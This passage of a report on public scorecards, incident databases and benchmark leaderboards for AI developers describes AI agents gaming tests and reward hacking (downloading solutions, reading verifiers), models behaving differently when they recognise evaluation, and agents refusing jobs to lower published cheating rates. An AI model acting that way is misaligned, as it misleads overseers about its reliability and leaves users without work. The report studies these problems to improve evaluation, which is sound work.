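| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
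| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall accuracy improved. Amazon and Kairos made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, so the gaps in the table are also their error rates on darker-skinned women, 31.37% for Amazon and 22.50% for Kairos.

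IBM's software still misclassified about 17% of darker-skinned women. IBM's own version of the test gave an error rate of 3.46% because it excluded every answer with a confidence score below 99%.

The comparison suggests that naming worked, but it lacks 2017 error rates for Amazon and Kairos. If Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women had been 50% in 2017, Amazon would have improved slightly more than IBM without being named. Raji and Buolamwini also chose the two companies deliberately, adding Amazon because police forces were using its software and Kairos because it had publicly discussed Gender Shades. Kairos had therefore already felt some of the pressure.

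The companies' own announcements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they released their updates, which makes it unlikely that they had planned the same changes anyway.

The effect of publicity is harder to separate from the effect of learning about the problem. IBM released its new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. If those counts start from the private notice in December, as they seem to, IBM's update came two weeks after the newspaper story, and IBM must have started work before the story ran. Every company in Gender Shades knew that publication would follow, so the study had no equivalent of the group in the Wisconsin hospital study that received only private reports.

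### Improvement on the tested task

After Raji and Buolamwini named Amazon, the company released a new version of its software. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested that version in October 2019, alongside software from Microsoft and from Clarifai, a company no earlier audit had covered. They used 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities to test performance on several tasks, including guessing age.

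| Company | Gap between best and worst groups, gender | Gap between best and worst groups, age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.47 points |
| Amazon | 0.50 points | 29.10 points |
| Clarifai | 19.10 points | 11.21 points |

Each group had 400 photographs, so Microsoft's gap on gender amounts to one photograph and Amazon's to two. The photographs were different from those in the 2018 test, so the fall in Amazon's gap from 31.37 points to 0.50 isn't an exact measure of improvement. But Clarifai's result shows that the new set wasn't easy for every system. Amazon had a large gap before anyone named it and almost none afterwards, which provides some of the evidence missing from the first comparison. Civil rights groups were also campaigning against Amazon's sales to police, so the audit may not be the only cause of the improvement.

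Microsoft and Amazon did much worse on age. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. The age results fit that explanation but can't prove it, because nobody had measured the same gap before the audits. Age is also a harder task. Microsoft's software was right 74% of the time and Amazon's 58%, even with an allowance of eight years either way. Clarifai's gap was smaller, but its software was right only 55% of the time.

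A 2019 NIST study of 189 face recognition algorithms gives another reason to doubt that the improvement spread. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A false match can lead police to the wrong person, which is worse than a wrong guess about gender. An agent developer could likewise reduce its agents' cheating on Gray Swan's scenarios without making them less likely to delete a customer's files.

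Amazon shareholders also cited the audit when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. In June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its technology for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to police until Congress passed a law governing it. These decisions went much further than the 2018 software updates, but they followed nationwide protests over racial equality, which probably influenced them far more than the two-year-old audit did.

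### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Gender Shades measured one fault that the companies could fix with better data. Later projects have tried to grade whole companies, year after year, on matters much harder to measure.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of an index that scores AI developers on how much they disclose. Its 100 indicators include whether a company reveals the energy it used to train its main model and whether it has a process for reporting misuse. The researchers gather the evidence, score each company out of 100 and let it respond before they publish.

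| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Original 100 | New 100 |
| Evidence | Public information | Companies' own reports | Companies' reports for seven, researchers' searches for six |

The rise in scores in 2024 was partly a success for scoring. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and several set up internal processes to prepare their reports. But the first edition had counted only what was already public, whereas the second asked companies to write a report and gave them credit for anything new in it. Several companies also earned points with little effort, by stating that they hadn't used human labour to create their training data.

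The average then fell by 17 points. One possible reason is that the 2025 edition added companies that disclose little, such as xAI, which scored 14. That can't be the whole explanation, because six companies that were in both editions also fell:

- Amazon by 2 points
- Anthropic by 5
- Google by 6
- OpenAI by 14
- Meta by 29
- Mistral by 37

Their scores fell by an average of 15.5 points, nearly as much as the whole index did, though Meta and Mistral account for most of the drop.

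The new indicators could explain much of this. The 2025 edition merged some of the old questions about risk and added harder ones, including one on how much a model's training data overlaps with the tests used to assess it, which no company answered adequately. Anthropic and Mistral didn't write their own reports in 2025, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves. Companies that wrote reports and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher, so the score partly measures how much work a company is willing to put in.

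At least one change can't be explained by the scoring method. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024, but not in 2025. It was still one of the three highest scorers.

Five of the largest companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little benefit in a very high one. That seems plausible, though similar companies may simply have similar habits. The fear of a low rank can't be very strong, because among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025.

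The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may ask for such information before they buy, which would give the companies a reason to publish it apart from the index.

Lawmakers may have taken more notice than the companies did. The researchers themselves say the first edition influenced the EU AI Act's transparency rules for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress. If they are right, the index could change disclosure through law even though its scores have fallen.

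Developers are more willing to publish test results when they control the presentation. Wan and colleagues found that companies report many evaluations of their main models, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them, and that only some companies let outsiders test the models before release. A company can quote a flattering outside result in its launch documents and omit an embarrassing one, but it can't remove an embarrassing result from a public ranking.

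### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the Summer 2026 edition, seven volunteer experts read the evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. The evidence comes from public documents and an optional company survey. The experts give letter grades, which convert to a score on the US grade-point scale.

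| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one received a higher grade, four a lower one and three the same. Some of these changes mean very little. OpenAI missed the 2.3 needed to keep its C+ by 0.02, and Meta cleared the 1.3 needed for a D+ by the same amount. If one of the seven experts had marked a company a full letter lower throughout, its score would have dropped by about 0.14. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are more convincing, because a D requires at least 1.0.

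Meta has the best claim to have improved. It failed the first edition in 2024, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Its grade has since risen to a D+, and the experts gave it some credit for new provisions on losing control of a model. But it rose from sixth place to fourth partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

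The index did persuade companies to answer questions. Cumming (2025) reported for the institute, in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that five companies took part in the survey for the first time in the Winter 2025 edition. But answering a survey takes much less effort than changing how a company builds its models, and it can raise a grade in an index that rewards openness.

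Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest-ranked companies in the index, had also made a more expensive commitment: to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers. By July 2026, all four had weakened or dropped it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the report as a sign that the industry's voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

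A slightly worse letter grade evidently wasn't enough to make the companies keep their most costly promise. Competition is the obvious explanation, since a company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. The index might still have slowed the retreat, but this is hard to test without an ungraded group of leading developers for comparison.

In 2024 the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the aim was "not to shame anybody", but the 2026 edition refers openly to "reputational pressure". Readers can learn little about any one agent from a company's grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

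### Scorecards that few companies answered

The AI Agent Index covers agents directly, and it had less success getting companies to reply. Staufer and colleagues collected 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used agents but did not grade them. Eight of those items concerned safety, and the team found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 fields. They found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents.

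A blank field doesn't prove that a company did no testing. The researchers recorded only information about the agent, so a company that built one on Claude or GPT got no credit for what Anthropic or OpenAI had published about the model. The rule is sensible because the software built around a model can change how it behaves, but it makes some companies look more secretive than they may be.

Staufer and colleagues sent the companies their entries and allowed four weeks for corrections. Only 23% of the companies replied in some form, and they gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Companies had little to lose by staying silent, since the index doesn't rank anyone and a blank field is unlikely to attract press coverage. Four weeks may also have been too short for an email from strangers to reach someone who could answer it.

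AI Lab Watch shows how hard it is for one person to create pressure. Zach Stein-Perlman scored leading developers against his list of actions they should take to make AI safer. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), he said that the original goal was partly to get attention, but that weeks before the launch he realised he wasn't on track to get it. He thought that even a thousand times as much public attention would still not be much.

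He told one commenter that a version meant to attract attention would need a credible organisation behind it, recognised experts to do the scoring, and criteria that more people could agree on. He expected someone else to produce one soon. The Future of Life Institute published its first index that December, and it fits his description well.

Stein-Perlman replaced his scorecard with a new one a year later. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing. An issue of his newsletter, listed in Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, calls xAI's safety framework "dreadful". xAI hadn't replied a week after he first published the criticism.

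His verdict is about how much attention the site got. A site with few readers could still influence staff at the companies it scores, but nobody has reported that this one did.

### What companies did after individual incidents

Scorecards give companies a general reason to improve. Incident reports contain specific accusations, so companies might be expected to answer them more specifically.

Richards and colleagues found no link between an identifiable responsible party and better accountability, and they found few voluntary responses from developers or deployers. Editors of the AI Incident Database had tagged 163 of its 4,743 news reports as responses, but the researchers found that 97% of these didn't meet the database's own definition. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The others were mostly quotations that journalists had obtained from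 a spokesperson, or reactions from victims, lawmakers and other people who weren't responsible for the incident.

Even the five official statements gave little detail. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, the company published an article about learning from the experience. Google admitted that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical pictures and said it was working on a fix. Richards and colleagues found that these companies promised to learn but didn't explain what they had learned or would do differently.

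Incidents in which one company was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of those with tagged responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with responses. This comparison doesn't show that naming a company makes a response less likely, because when nobody knows who was responsible, any response must come from someone else. Most of these cases were deepfakes, and the responses included parents demanding action from a school after pupils had shared fake nude pictures of their classmates. Such responses are evidence of public anger and can lead to new laws, but they don't show that an unnamed developer was held to account.

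Who was harmed and whether a law applied seem to matter more. In seven of the incidents with responses, a company that both developed and deployed the AI harmed its users. In three of those seven, authorities acted under existing laws, such as trading and data protection laws. In most of the others, the company did little more than acknowledge the problem or temporarily switch off a feature. By contrast, Microsoft opened a formal inquiry within a month when its AI harmed another organisation. Richards and colleagues rightly call this pattern tentative, given how few cases there are.

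Company filings show a similar pattern. Companies listed on US stock markets must warn investors about important risks and can face legal liability for misleading them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to filings that the companies involved made before and after each one. In half the cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk before the incident and did not mention it in its next regular filing.

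In 1,049 cases, the company hadn't previously disclosed the type of risk involved. Companies added that risk to their next filing in 99 of those cases, or about 9%. Only 1% of all incidents led to new wording about the incident itself, and the companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Two Claude models did most of the sorting, though they agreed closely with a human on samples. The result also depends on how strictly one matches an incident to a warning. The share that companies never disclosed falls from 50% to 42% with seven broad types of risk instead of 24 narrow ones, and to 26% if a warning about any kind of AI harm counts.

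Filings are a narrow test of whether a company responded, because they cover risks to investors, and a company might repair a product without mentioning it to them. Allmendinger and colleagues give two examples from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's owner. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk in the first case but not the second. Across all the incidents, companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large.

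Some companies have repaired their agents or the systems around them after well-known failures, as Railway did after the PocketOS deletion, Microsoft after EchoLeak and OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Each had a specific fault to fix and a strong reason to fix it, such as a customer who had lost data or an intruder in its servers. It's hard to tell how much a public entry under the company's name added to its motivation.

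### Naming lawyers who file invented citations

Public lists can also name the people who use AI instead of the companies that make it. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so his entries are much better verified than most records of AI incidents.

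The best-known case is Mata v. Avianca. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a document citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side challenged the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

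News of the case travelled widely. The programmer Simon Willison had hoped that it would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, but in a 2025 blog post, also called *AI Hallucination Cases*, he called that assumption naive. The database was still small when he wrote this. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* counted 129 cases at about the same time. Later counts come from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the database itself, and Vaquill, a legal technology company.

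| Date | Cases in the database | New cases a day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| About the end of May 2025 | 129 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | Just under 3 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The database grew seventeenfold in less than a year and a half, so publicity and fines haven't stopped people from filing fake citations. They may still have discouraged it. If people now draft ten times as many filings with AI and courts catch fake citations in five times as many, the share of AI-drafted filings caught with them has halved. The count has also risen because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fake citations, partly because of cases like Mata.

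The number of new cases a day stopped rising in 2026, even though more people were presumably using AI for legal work. Lawyers may be becoming more careful, judges may have stopped writing about every fake citation, or Charlotin may be adding cases as fast as he can. An analysis of American lawyers in the database by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society went out of date almost immediately.

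Many people in the database aren't lawyers. In three of its five cases from April to June 2023, the person at fault was representing themselves. Such people have no professional reputation to protect, may never go to court again, and probably don't read the legal press, so naming them can't teach much to the next person in the same position. The Stanford analysis left them out because it was studying lawyers, and any measure of deterrence should also separate the two groups.

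The database puts little pressure on AI developers. Its column for the tool often records only that the court implied the use of AI, and in *Mata* the lawyers paid the fine, not OpenAI. Buying a specialist product doesn't remove the risk. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time.

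When Microsoft corrected its face-analysis software, every customer got the better version at once. Lawyers, however, have to learn individually to check citations, and a new group of them starts using AI every month. Courts can speed this up with rules, and the UNC Law Library mentions one that now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Developers could do more by building the check into their products, which would also protect people who have never heard of Mata v. Avianca. Charlotin has already built an automatic citation checker, PelAIkan, from his work on the database.

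## How scores and records are gamed

Gaming means improving a published score without improving what it is supposed to measure, and it isn't always dishonest. When Microsoft and Amazon fixed the gender problems in their face-analysis software but left it doing badly on age, they may have been working on the fault that was getting the most attention. The score misleads people whether or not the company meant it to, and some companies have gone much further deliberately. Incident records are the easiest to game, because a company can stop looking for incidents or keep quiet about them, while gaming test scores takes more ingenuity.

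### Choosing what gets measured

In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but a surgeon who has examined a patient knows things that aren't in any database, so surgeons could improve their figures by turning away the people most likely to die.

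Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this in the records of elderly American heart patients from 1987 to 1994. They measured illness by patients' hospital costs and days in hospital over the previous year. After the report cards came out, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill, relative to the trend in other states. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away, showed no such change. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

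In the published figures, deaths within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point compared with other states, and earlier researchers had taken similar falls as evidence of better care. But Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Among those who had been in hospital during the previous year, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, on a base of 9.4%. The results for all heart attack patients give a much fairer picture, because surgeons can choose whom they operate on but not who has a heart attack.

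The study covers at most the first four years of report cards, and Dranove and colleagues note that the long-run effects could be better. Some of the early changes may also have helped, since the sickest heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals.

On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Developers could test several versions of a model there privately and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena measures what people like, not how often agents fail, but the same method would work on a leaderboard of agent failures.

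To test how much this helps, the researchers, several of whom worked for the AI company Cohere, entered the same Cohere model twice without telling the site. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The site, now called Arena, replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That's true, but a company that can keep only the higher score still gets a higher place for the same model.

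We can estimate the size of the benefit. If all the versions are equally good,

expected gain from luck = c × standard error of one score

where c is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, about 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The margin on the Cohere scores was roughly 21 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and 27 identical versions would gain about 22 points. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two figures are compatible if the extra votes cut the standard error to about 5 points.

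Versions of a model usually differ, so a developer can pick the one that best suits the test. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version that people could download.

Singh and colleagues also disagree with Arena about who could use private testing. They found no private versions from academic labs and suspect that only some companies knew they could enter several. Arena says every developer could enter several, and that its rules had been public since March 2024.

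The same trick would work on a table of cheating rates. Suppose an agent cheats in 4% of runs, and a test consists of 125 independent runs. One version has about a 4% chance of scoring 0.8% or lower. If the developer tests 27 equally bad versions, the chance that at least one scores that low is about 65%. Gray Swan runs the tests for its tracker itself on each new release and publishes every result, so a developer has no obvious way to use this trick there.

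### Improving only the tested part

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests cars in the United States, introduced a test for glancing crashes, in which only the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a "good" rating.

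The institute then tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), only one would have rated good again. Three would have been acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The structure of the worst, a Toyota RAV4, was pushed in up to 13 inches further than on the driver's side. Two of the others looked the same on both sides but were much weaker on the passenger's side.

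The carmakers seem to have been responding to the test. IIHS also ran an older test, which covers 40% of a car's width, on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, and both did well. Countries where people drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so carmakers already had a reason to strengthen both sides. It would be harsh to call strengthening the driver's side first cheating, because IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start there if that was quicker, and cars often have no front passenger.

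IIHS introduced a passenger-side test in 2017, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. By 2023, virtually every car it tested rated good on both sides. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) also found that drivers of cars with a good driver-side rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjustments for the type of car and driver. So the original test probably saved lives even while carmakers neglected the passenger side, which they fixed once IIHS rated it.

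AI developers can get a similar effect by training on test material. Singh and colleagues trained several versions of a model, varying only the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena. When that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions drawn from the same source, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment can't show how much a company could raise its ranking on the site itself. The objection is fair, but the experiment does show that a model can double its score on one test without getting much better at anything else. Likewise, an agent trained until it never deleted the wrong file from a shared build cache might still delete a customer's database.

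Some agents also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore tells readers to interpret an absence of observed failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Transformer reports that Apollo, an outside evaluator, found low rates of misbehaviour in the same model. Apollo said these rates weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because the model recognised tests more often.

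### Pressure on the scorer

Scores can also rise because the people who give them become more generous. In San Diego, a restaurant needs 90 points out of 100 on its hygiene inspection to get an A. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) found that 703 restaurants had scored exactly 90 and only two had scored 89. Of 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C.

An inspector can easily bring a score to exactly 90, because whether a dirty surface loses two points or four is partly a matter of judgement. One San Diego inspector told a newspaper in 1980 what happened when a restaurant was on 89: "I usually warn somebody at that point." Some restaurants may have cleaned just enough to reach 90, but that is unlikely to explain why hundreds scored exactly 90 while almost none scored 89. Restaurants can also pay for another inspection soon after a bad one, though Ho found too few of these to explain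 the gap.

New York City began giving restaurants letter grades in 2010, so inspection scores from before and after can be compared. Lower scores are better, and 13 is the worst score that still earns an A.

| | Inspections that scored 13 | Inspections that scored 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Before grading | 1,424 | 1,784 |
| After grading | 3,923 | 1,416 |

Before restaurants were graded, a score of 13 was slightly less common than 14, but afterwards it was nearly three times as common. Ho acknowledges that restaurants might have been cleaning up just enough to get an A, but average scores were getting worse, which showed no sign of general improvement.

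Meltzer and colleagues found a large improvement in New York, but they looked at final inspections, which include the second visits that restaurants get after missing an A. Scores bunched most sharply at 13, the cutoff for an A, on those second visits. Some of the improvement may therefore come from inspectors scoring generously near the cutoff, although Meltzer and colleagues didn't test this.

New York's scores also predicted later cleanliness poorly. The score from one inspection explained less than 2% of the variation in scores at the next comparable one, compared with about a quarter in San Diego. When scores vary this much from one inspection to the next, an inspector can take a point off with little risk that anyone could show the score was wrong.

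According to a newspaper report that Ho cites, several pizzerias, a bagel shop and a Dunkin' Donuts avoided grades altogether by registering as supermarkets or wholesalers, which the city doesn't grade.

Most AI leaderboards publish a percentage and have no pass mark, so nobody gains much from raising a score by half a point. Letter grades create a stronger incentive because a small increase can change the grade. The AI Safety Index uses letter grades, but OpenAI narrowly missed a C+, which suggests that nobody was rounding its score up. AI developers have more influence over evaluators who need their permission to test unreleased models.

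### Cheating through the harness

Whoever builds an agent's harness can cheat even if the model behaves perfectly. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to do at a computer's command line, and a program called a verifier checks whether they completed them. A 2026 audit of agent benchmarks found that a top entry on Terminal-Bench 2 had access to the verifier in 415 of 429 runs (97%). An agent that can read the verifier knows what it has to produce to pass.

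The entry was probably Pilot, from the company QuantFlow. In a public list of violations, the Terminal-Bench team says that Pilot's setup uploaded the folder of tests for each task. QuantFlow said this was an accident caused by how it had adapted its code for the submission. The team removed the entry and invited the company to try again. The upload may well have been an accident, and the agent may not have read the files, but the score couldn't be trusted.

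The list includes two other agents:

- **OB-1**, from OpenBlock, had encrypted solutions stored inside the agent program. The team removed it, and the company apologised. An earlier entry had changed the time limits, which OpenBlock said it hadn't known was against the rules.
- **ForgeCode** starts each task by writing a file of instructions for itself. In several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The team changed the scores for those runs to zero.

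Terminal-Bench calls it cheating when the people who submit an agent give it an unfair advantage, and reward hacking when the model finds a loophole itself. The distinction matters when a leaderboard names companies. A developer whose model ran inside OB-1 had no obvious part in hiding the solutions, so the leaderboard shouldn't attribute the violation to that developer.

Companies can challenge a finding of reward hacking on Terminal-Bench, and they should be able to, because the AI judge that reads the runs will make mistakes. But New York restaurants became much better at winning appeals once their grades were public. If Terminal-Bench published its original findings beside the revised ones, readers could see whether some companies were improving their scores mainly through appeals.

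### Scoring well by doing less

On Gray Swan's cheating test, an agent that refused every job would get a perfect score of 0%, and so would one that gave up at the first difficulty. Here is an invented example with two agents that each get the same 100 jobs:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0 | 60 |
| Finished honestly | 80 | 30 |
| Tried honestly and failed | 16 | 8 |
| Cheated | 4 | 2 |
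| Published cheating rate | 4% | 2% |
| Cheating rate on jobs attempted | 4% | 5% |

Agent B gets the better score, although it is slightly more likely to cheat on the jobs it attempts and finishes less than half as many. Like the New York surgeons, it avoided the cases most likely to hurt its record. Dividing the number of cheating incidents by the number of jobs attempted helps, but not enough, because the jobs it refused were probably the hardest, where cheating is most likely.

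A failure rate therefore needs a usefulness score beside it, such as the share of jobs an agent finished without cheating. In this example that share is 80% for A and 30% for B, so a customer can see how much less B gets done because it is cautious. Kouremetis reports something close to this for his models on hacking tasks, and for some models the pass rate was up to five times the rate without cheating.

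A usefulness score can also reward the wrong behavior. If a task is impossible, as one of AISI's was by mistake, the agent should stop and say so. A tester who counts that as a failure gives developers a reason to train agents that never give up, which could easily lead to more cheating. The fairest method is to measure usefulness only on tasks an agent can properly finish, and give full credit for an honest report that a task can't be done. The same applies to tasks an agent should refuse because they would harm someone.

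### What the defences stop and what they cost

Keeping test items private, as Gray Swan does, keeps the answers off the internet and out of most training data. Terminal-Bench's tasks are public and its agents can use the internet, which is how ForgeCode's agent got its solutions. But a tester can't hide a question from a company that runs its model on its own servers. People typed new questions into Chatbot Arena every day, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the resulting data. A contract can forbid a company to train on such questions, but outsiders would struggle to check whether it complied.

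Keeping a test private also makes its faults harder to find. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the agents' ranking. Anyone can check a public test this way, but the same faults in a private one could go unnoticed for years.

Replacing the items regularly limits how long a developer can benefit from training on them. But new items may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a better score may not mean a better agent. The tester can deal with this by running older models on the new items too, which takes time and money. A cheaper way to detect training on the test is to quietly test something close to the rated item, as IIHS did in 2016. If an agent never touches a colleague's files in a build cache but often deletes them from a shared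 folder, its developer has probably trained it for the test.

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every version a developer tests, which would stop developers from hiding bad results. They also suggest limiting private versions, perhaps to three at a time. But developers might test less before release if every poor result became public, and Arena argues that early feedback helps them choose better models. The publication rule also can't stop a developer from building its own copy of the test and using it privately to pick the best version.

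Arena proposed a milder rule. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the score would be marked as provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. That seems too lenient, since picking the best of even ten identical versions would raise the score by about one and a half standard errors through luck. It would be better to test the chosen version again and publish only the second result. This removes the gain from luck, but it doesn't correct for a developer tailoring the version to the test, and it works only if the version tested is the one people can use.

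Audits of run logs catch many of the cheats that a verifier misses, and can change scores substantially. NIST encourages evaluators to use AI tools to look for cheating in their logs and to share what they find. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic reported pass rates near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same set of hacking exercises without auditing for cheating, so nobody can tell how many of those passes were legitimate. Terminal-Bench now requires logs for every passing run and gives a run zero if the judge finds reward hacking.

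Reading the logs costs money, and logs can't show everything. A log may look like honest work even if the model learned the answers in training or the agent has solutions hidden in its program. Cheating can also change form. When Kouremetis gave his models stricter warnings, their cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. Terminal-Bench plans to publish its judge so that companies can check their entries before submitting them. This would help honest companies, but a dishonest one could keep adjusting its agent until the judge no longer flagged its cheating.

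Scoring agents on a sample of their real work avoids several of these problems. Developers can't train on jobs that don't exist yet, and agents have no separate test to detect. Refusals also show up, because each one leaves a customer without work they wanted done. The study of 8,600 real coding sessions shows that this kind of sampling is possible, but customers lose some privacy because their sessions may contain passwords, unpublished code or personal data. Detecting rare failures also requires a very large sample.

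Companies are also hard to compare because their customers do different work. An agent that people trust with live databases has more chances to do serious damage than one that mostly drafts emails. Researchers can adjust for this, but logs don't record everything that makes a job hard. Officials had the same problem when they adjusted surgeons' death rates. A company that picks the sessions itself can leave out the embarrassing ones, so an outside group should draw them at random from the full set of logs, with customers' consent and the personal details removed.

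## Defamation and other legal risks of publishing

A company that appears on a public list of failures can sue the publisher for damage to its reputation. In the United States, the claim will usually fail if the publisher got its facts right and was open about its methods. But defending against the claim can take years and cost more than a volunteer project has, so a small publisher may take an entry down even if the claim is weak.

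### What the company has to prove

Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to others, that harms the reputation of the person or company it describes. The publisher must also have been at fault, and the degree of fault required depends on who is suing, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990) explains. A public figure must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, a standard called "actual malice". A private person or company has to show only some degree of fault, usually carelessness.

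OpenAI would probably count as a public figure in a dispute about its agents, since it regularly argues about AI safety in public. PocketOS, the car rental software company that lost its database, might not, so a careless mistake about PocketOS is riskier for a publisher than the same mistake about OpenAI.

A company that sues the media over a matter of public concern also has to prove that the statement is false. This matters for agent incidents because the logs may be missing, and then nobody can prove what happened.

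Product disparagement is a related legal claim that covers statements about goods and services. Saying that an agent deletes files is a statement about the product, but saying that its developer hides the deletions is about the company. To win a disparagement claim, the company generally has to prove that the statement cost it money. An AI developer would often struggle to prove this, because customers switch models for many reasons.

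### Honest mistakes in product reviews

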